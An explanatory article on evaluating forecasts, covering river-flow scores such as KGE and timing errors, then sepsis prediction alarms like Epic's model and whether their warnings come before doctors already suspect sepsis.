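River models also need memory, because water from today's rain may reach a town days later. The danger is that a model forecasts the right flood at the wrong time. Suppose the flow on five days is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. One model forecasts 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, which is the right peak a day late. Another forecasts 2 every day. The late forecast is wrong by 10 on two days, once for the missed flood and once for the false alarm, so its MSE is (100 + 100)/5 = 40. The flat forecast has a much better MSE of (4 + 4 + 64 + 4 + 4)/5 = 16, even though it predicts no flood.

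General forecasting models can have the same problem. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the forecasting benchmark TIME, show a forecast by the model TimesFM 2.5 that has a good error score but misses the spikes in the data.

Hydrologists often use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which splits a forecast's quality into three parts:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between the forecast and the observations, α is the forecast's standard deviation divided by that of the observations, and β is the same ratio for the means. All three equal 1 for a perfect forecast. The table adds a third forecast, which has the flood on the right day but at half the height (0, 0, 5, 0, 0).

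| Forecast | MSE | r | α | β | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right peak, one day late | 40 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Flat forecast of 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.41 |
| Half the peak, right day | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

*The correlation of a flat forecast is undefined and conventionally counts as 0.*

KGE ranks the late forecast slightly above the flat one. Its three parts are more informative than the total. For the late forecast, α and β are perfect and only r is bad, so the error is in the timing or shape of the flood. The half-sized flood is timed correctly but is the wrong size.

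Two other measures show the delay directly. The peak-timing error is the time between the observed peak and the nearest forecast peak, which here is one day. Lagged correlation compares the observations with the forecast shifted by a given number of steps. Shifting the late forecast one day earlier raises its correlation from −0.25 to 1, because the delay is its only error.

If a model forecasts every flood peak a day late, users can correct it by subtracting a day. If it forecasts some peaks a day early and others a day late, the timing errors can average zero, but no fixed correction works. An evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the timing errors, regardless of direction. The evaluator should count missed and false peaks too, because a flat forecast has no peak to measure and would otherwise drop out of the results.

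### Training a river model on a different score

The choice of score also affects what a model learns. If a forecast has the right mean, then

NSE = 2αr − α²

For a given correlation r, Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is highest when α, the standard deviation of modelled flow divided by that of observed flow, equals r. A model with a correlation of 0.8 scores 0.60 if its flow varies as much as the real river's, but 0.64 if it varies 20% less. Training on squared error therefore favours models that underestimate floods. Gupta and colleagues showed this in 2009 and proposed Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) as a remedy, since it is highest when α is 1, whatever the correlation.

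KGE compares the flow with its long-term mean, which is a weak standard for a river with wet winters and dry summers. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces this mean with one that changes over time. It divides the record into 30-day sections and calculates the average flow in each. The new score has three parts: how well the model reproduces these averages, how much its flow varies around them, and how well that variation correlates with the observed variation.

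They tested the score on 15 US rivers with 20 years of daily data. For each river, they trained three models based on physical stores of water, such as snow and soil, and three small LSTMs. They trained each model once with KGE and once with the new score. They report detailed results for the most complex physical model. Whichever score they used in training, its KGE was about 0.8 or higher on every river, on a scale where a constant forecast of the mean scores 0. The new score showed a large difference between the two versions that KGE did not. On the new score, the versions trained with KGE ranged from −0.40 to 0.75, and those trained with the new score ranged from about 0.60 to 0.87.

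The new score mainly improved low and medium flows, for the LSTMs as well as the physical models. Jawad and colleagues credit this to accounting for changing conditions, but it may also come from the formula, which measures the error in each 30-day average relative to the observed average. An error of 0.5 mm a day adds 0.25 to the sum when the observed average is 1 mm a day, but only 0.0025 when it is 10 mm a day. Dry months therefore count far more than they do under squared error.

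The improvement may also look larger than it would on new data, because Jawad and colleagues selected each model partly on its results in the evaluation years. They trained each model from ten random starting points and kept the version with the best average result over the training and evaluation years.

The models predicted high flows about equally well with both scores, and slightly worse with the new one on a few rivers. When Jawad and colleagues shortened the sections to one day, the models consistently underestimated the highest flows.

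Jawad and colleagues say that the new score also improves the timing of high flows, but they judged this from charts and didn't measure peak-timing errors. The correlation part of the score, which should rise if timing improves, hardly changed. Daily averages are too coarse for some uses. If a river peaks at 6 a.m. and the model predicts the peak at 6 p.m. on the same day, the daily data show no timing error, but people who rely on the forecast might be at home when the water arrives.

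## Sepsis alarms: whether the warning comes before the doctor's suspicion

A hospital alarm can sound hours before the event it predicts and still give the doctor no new information. Sepsis alarms are the best-studied example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, but no single test can confirm the diagnosis. Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. They may also start antibiotics and fluids immediately.

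Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model uses the patient's record to update a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and an alarm sounds when a patient's score reaches it.

Researchers usually grade such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 4, and three without it have 6, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Each patient gets many scores during a stay, and researchers often use the highest, regardless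 of when the patient reached it.

### An alarm seven hours after the blood test

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared Epic's model with an older warning score at five Colorado hospitals. Epic's model had the better AUROC, 0.73 compared with 0.62. But it reached the alarm threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for the patient's first lactate test, and at least four hours after in three quarters of cases.

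The delay was partly due to how the model was deployed. It didn't run in the emergency departments, and patients got their first score a median of seven hours after admission. If a doctor ordered a lactate test on arrival, the model could not have sounded an alarm first.

### Scores from before the first order

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of them with sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals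 or patients.

The 2021 study ignored scores from after the onset of sepsis, but it kept those from between the doctor's first order and the onset. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, removed these as well. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that someone suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the official criteria. They calculated the results three times, each time with fewer scores:

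| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 5 |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 12 |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 19 |

*From Kamran and colleagues, at the hospital's alarm threshold. The last column follows from the published share of flagged patients who had sepsis.*

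In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

The missing orders explain only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction also gets harder the earlier it is made. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop more than half as large as that of Epic's model.

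Using each patient's highest score may exaggerate the drop further. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into their stay, while those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. At three scores an hour, that is about 15 scores compared with 258. If scores were independent random numbers, and all scores up to discharge counted for patients without sepsis, a patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum only about 5% of the time (15/273). Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much smaller, but an AUROC slightly below 0.5 doesn't show that the model ranks patients backwards.

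### How suspicion gets into the score

A doctor who is worried about a patient orders tests, and the orders and results go into the record. The model was trained on past records in which patients with such entries often turned out to have sepsis, so it raises the score. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary data leakage, in which a model is tested with information from the future, such as a discharge code. A lactate order is already in the record when the model reads it, so a check for future information won't flag the order. Orders can also be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models given only administrative data and records of the care team's activity, without vital signs,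 test results or notes, did almost as well as published models with full records.

Even without the orders, a model's inputs can reveal a doctor's suspicion, because a lactate result exists only if somebody asked for the test. *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) left out antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so that the model wouldn't simply detect that doctors were already treating sepsis, but found that the laboratory data still carried information about when staff took samples. *SepsisLens* (Ou and Li, 2026) deliberately includes the time since each measurement and whether staff have ever taken it, because the decision to measure can reflect concern about the patient.

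Doctors' decisions also affect what counts as sepsis. Under the common Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, which researchers identify by a culture together with antibiotics. If doctors never suspect or treat the infection, the patient doesn't count as a case. The evaluation then records any alarm for that patient as false, even though an alarm would be most valuable for such a patient.

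### A perfect score that is always an hour late

Yang and colleagues prove that a model can rank patients perfectly and give long warning of the event, yet always sound the alarm after the doctor's suspicion. Their example is easier to follow with clock times. Suppose doctors suspect every patient who will develop sepsis and nobody else, and each case goes like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
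| 10:00 | The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test and a culture |
| 11:00 | The model reads the orders and sounds the alarm |
| 19:00 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis |

Every patient with sepsis gets a high score and every other patient a low one, so the AUROC is 1. The alarm comes eight hours before the onset, but one hour after the doctor's order. The general rule is

lead time before onset = lead time before recognition + time from recognition to onset

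which here is 8 = −1 + 9. The nine hours are the doctor's achievement, and a study that measures only against onset credits the model with eight of them. If a slow laboratory delays the recorded onset from 19:00 to 23:00, the model's lead time before onset rises to 12 hours, while its lead time before recognition is still minus one.

The alarm in this example gives the doctor no new information. The model's performance also depends on the doctors it copies, so the alarm would help least in hospitals whose doctors often overlook sepsis, where it is most needed. Yang and colleagues imagine two groups of doctors whose suspicions are right 90% and 60% of the time, in a population where half the patients have the condition. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from both groups learns to predict a 75% risk after an order and 25% otherwise. Its predictions are right 90% of the time with the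 first group and 60% with the second. In the second group, its Brier score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone.

The proof shows only that good results on the usual measures don't guarantee an early alarm. Determining whether a particular model is late requires data.

### Four measures of an alarm

An evaluator can describe an alarm's usefulness better with four measures:

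- **Event recall** is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounds before onset.
- **Lead time before onset** is the time from the alarm until the patient meets the criteria.
- **Lead time before recognition** is the time from the alarm until the first sign that staff suspect sepsis. It is negative if the alarm comes later.
- **False alarms per true alarm** is (1 − precision) / precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

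As with weather warnings, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. It also makes the alarm sound earlier. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared Epic's score with three standard checklists across 60,507 admissions. At a threshold of 8, the score was more accurate than all three but slower to turn positive than two of them. Epic responded in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers use a lower threshold and so get more timely alerts. That is a fair objection, but those customers presumably also get more false alerts.

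Moor and colleagues used three of the four measures, but not lead time before recognition, on data from 156,309 intensive care stays in three countries. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, 39% of alarms were correct (1.5 false alarms per true alarm), and the median lead time before onset was 3.7 hours. On databases the model hadn't trained on, 29% of alarms were correct (2.4 false alarms per true alarm), and the median lead time fell to 1.75 hours.

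The number of false alarms depends on how common sepsis is. Moor and colleagues calculated their number for a unit where 17% of patients develop sepsis, and their figures imply that the alarm sounds for about a quarter of patients without it. On a ward where 5% develop sepsis, the same model would produce about six false alarms for each true one.

Ou and Li, in their recent study of four groups of intensive-care patients, also report event recall and lead time before onset. Their false alarm rate is the share of hours with an alarm among patients who never develop sepsis. At a private hospital it was 0.019. At that rate, a unit with 20 such patients would have an alarm in about nine of its 480 patient-hours each day. Ou and Li don't compare the alarms with the doctors' orders either, although their model's inputs include when staff last made each measurement.

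Lead times can mislead even when the reference point is right. Ou and Li calculate the median lead time only over cases where the alarm came before onset. If a model flags one of ten patients 12 hours before onset and misses the other nine, its median lead time is still 12 hours, so the median always has to be reported alongside event recall.

### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. They calculated the results first with predictions made before the onset of sepsis, then with those made before the first order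 for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, scores before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, scores before recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead time before recognition | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

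*From Wong and colleagues (2026). The false alarms are for a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases before onset, and count each patient once.*

This is much better evidence of early warning than there was for the first version. The new model still ranks patients well without access to the three orders. In Oregon, however, the lead time shrinks by two thirds when it is measured against doctors' recognition of sepsis instead of its onset, while the AUROC hardly changes. A quarter of the alarms there gave doctors almost no advance warning.

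The rise from 0.47 to 0.80 or more reflects differences between the tests as well as between the versions of the product. On the 2026 patients, the old version's AUROC before onset was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.62 in the 2024 study. The new study uses another definition of sepsis and includes people who went home from the emergency department after a few hours. Many of them were probably never very ill, which makes them easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. The two health systems with the shortest visits also have the highest AUROCs. Wong and colleagues instead attribute this to the model being better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. They also made a fair comparison of the two versions by testing both on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site.

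Other features of the study may also make the model look better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The alarm was also in use during the study. If it led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a borderline patient, that patient could then be counted as a sepsis case, and the prediction as correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates didn't change when the new version replaced the old.

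Staff would also see more false alarms than the table shows, since a patient can set off the alarm many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

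By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### When did the doctor suspect it?

Nobody records the moment a doctor starts to worry, so researchers use a substitute, such as the time of an order, and any substitute can come before or after the actual suspicion. If a doctor has been watching a patient closely since 8:00 but orders nothing until 10:00, an alarm at 9:00 appears an hour early. If a hospital tests lactate in every patient with a fever, the order may not reflect any suspicion, and a useful alarm an hour later appears late. In the 2024 study, 38% of lactate orders came from order sets (prepared bundles of orders), so some may have been routine.

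Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the substitute in advance and repeating the analysis with others. Wong and colleagues did this for the new version, and at each site the AUROC varied by no more than 0.02 across antibiotics, lactate and cultures. Kamran and colleagues found more variation for the old version, with an AUROC of 0.53 before the first culture order and 0.61 before the first fluids.

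Even an alarm that comes before every order may not have detected anything yet, since it might be a lucky guess about a patient who is still well. Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test for developers who claim that their model recognizes sepsis before doctors do. Independent reviewers go through the record hour by hour, seeing only what was available at the time, and decide when the evidence first justified concern. Suppose they decide that it did not justify concern at 6:00 but did at 8:00. An alarm at 9:00, followed by the doctor's first order at 10:00, then supports the claim. An alarm at 5:00 is a prediction, and one at 7:00 could be either prediction or recognition. This review takes a lot of expert time, so Yang and colleagues suggest doing it on a sample.

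### Does the alarm have to come first?

An alarm after the first suspicion can still help if treatment is slow. In the example with clock times, the doctor orders tests at 10:00 and might wait for the results before starting antibiotics at 13:00. An alarm at 11:00 could get the antibiotics started up to two hours earlier. It may also reach a pharmacist or senior doctor who doesn't know about the tests. For this use, evaluators should measure how long before treatment the alarm comes.

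The old version offers little support for this defence. Its AUROC was only 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues included scores from after the test orders but before the first antibiotics or fluids. Timing measures can't show whether a model improves patients' care, because an early alarm is useless if staff ignore it. Only a trial can show that, and few researchers have run one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured clinical outcomes.

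The randomized trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another review, describes two that found faster treatment. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, a warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days versus 22.5). In a Thai hospital, an alarm raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

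A third trial found no benefit from an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Scott and colleagues switched the alert on at several sites in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the rate of early treatment was practically the same with and without the alert (39.0% and 38.9%), and the alert made no material difference to the time to antibiotics or the number of patients who went into shock.

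The most impressive figure comes from a non-randomized study of about 590,000 patients at five hospitals that used an alarm called TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded within three hours than when they didn't. But staff may respond faster to patients with clear symptoms or on quieter wards, and those patients might have done better anyway.

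A positive trial also doesn't prove that the alarm came before the doctors suspected sepsis. In the emergency department, most of the benefit may have come from the message to the pharmacist. Researchers could find out by running the model silently for the control group and recording the times of the first order, the first antibiotics and the alarm for every patient. If first orders come earlier in the alarm group, the alarm has led doctors to suspect sepsis sooner. If only the antibiotics come earlier, the alarm has helped staff to act on a suspicion they already had.
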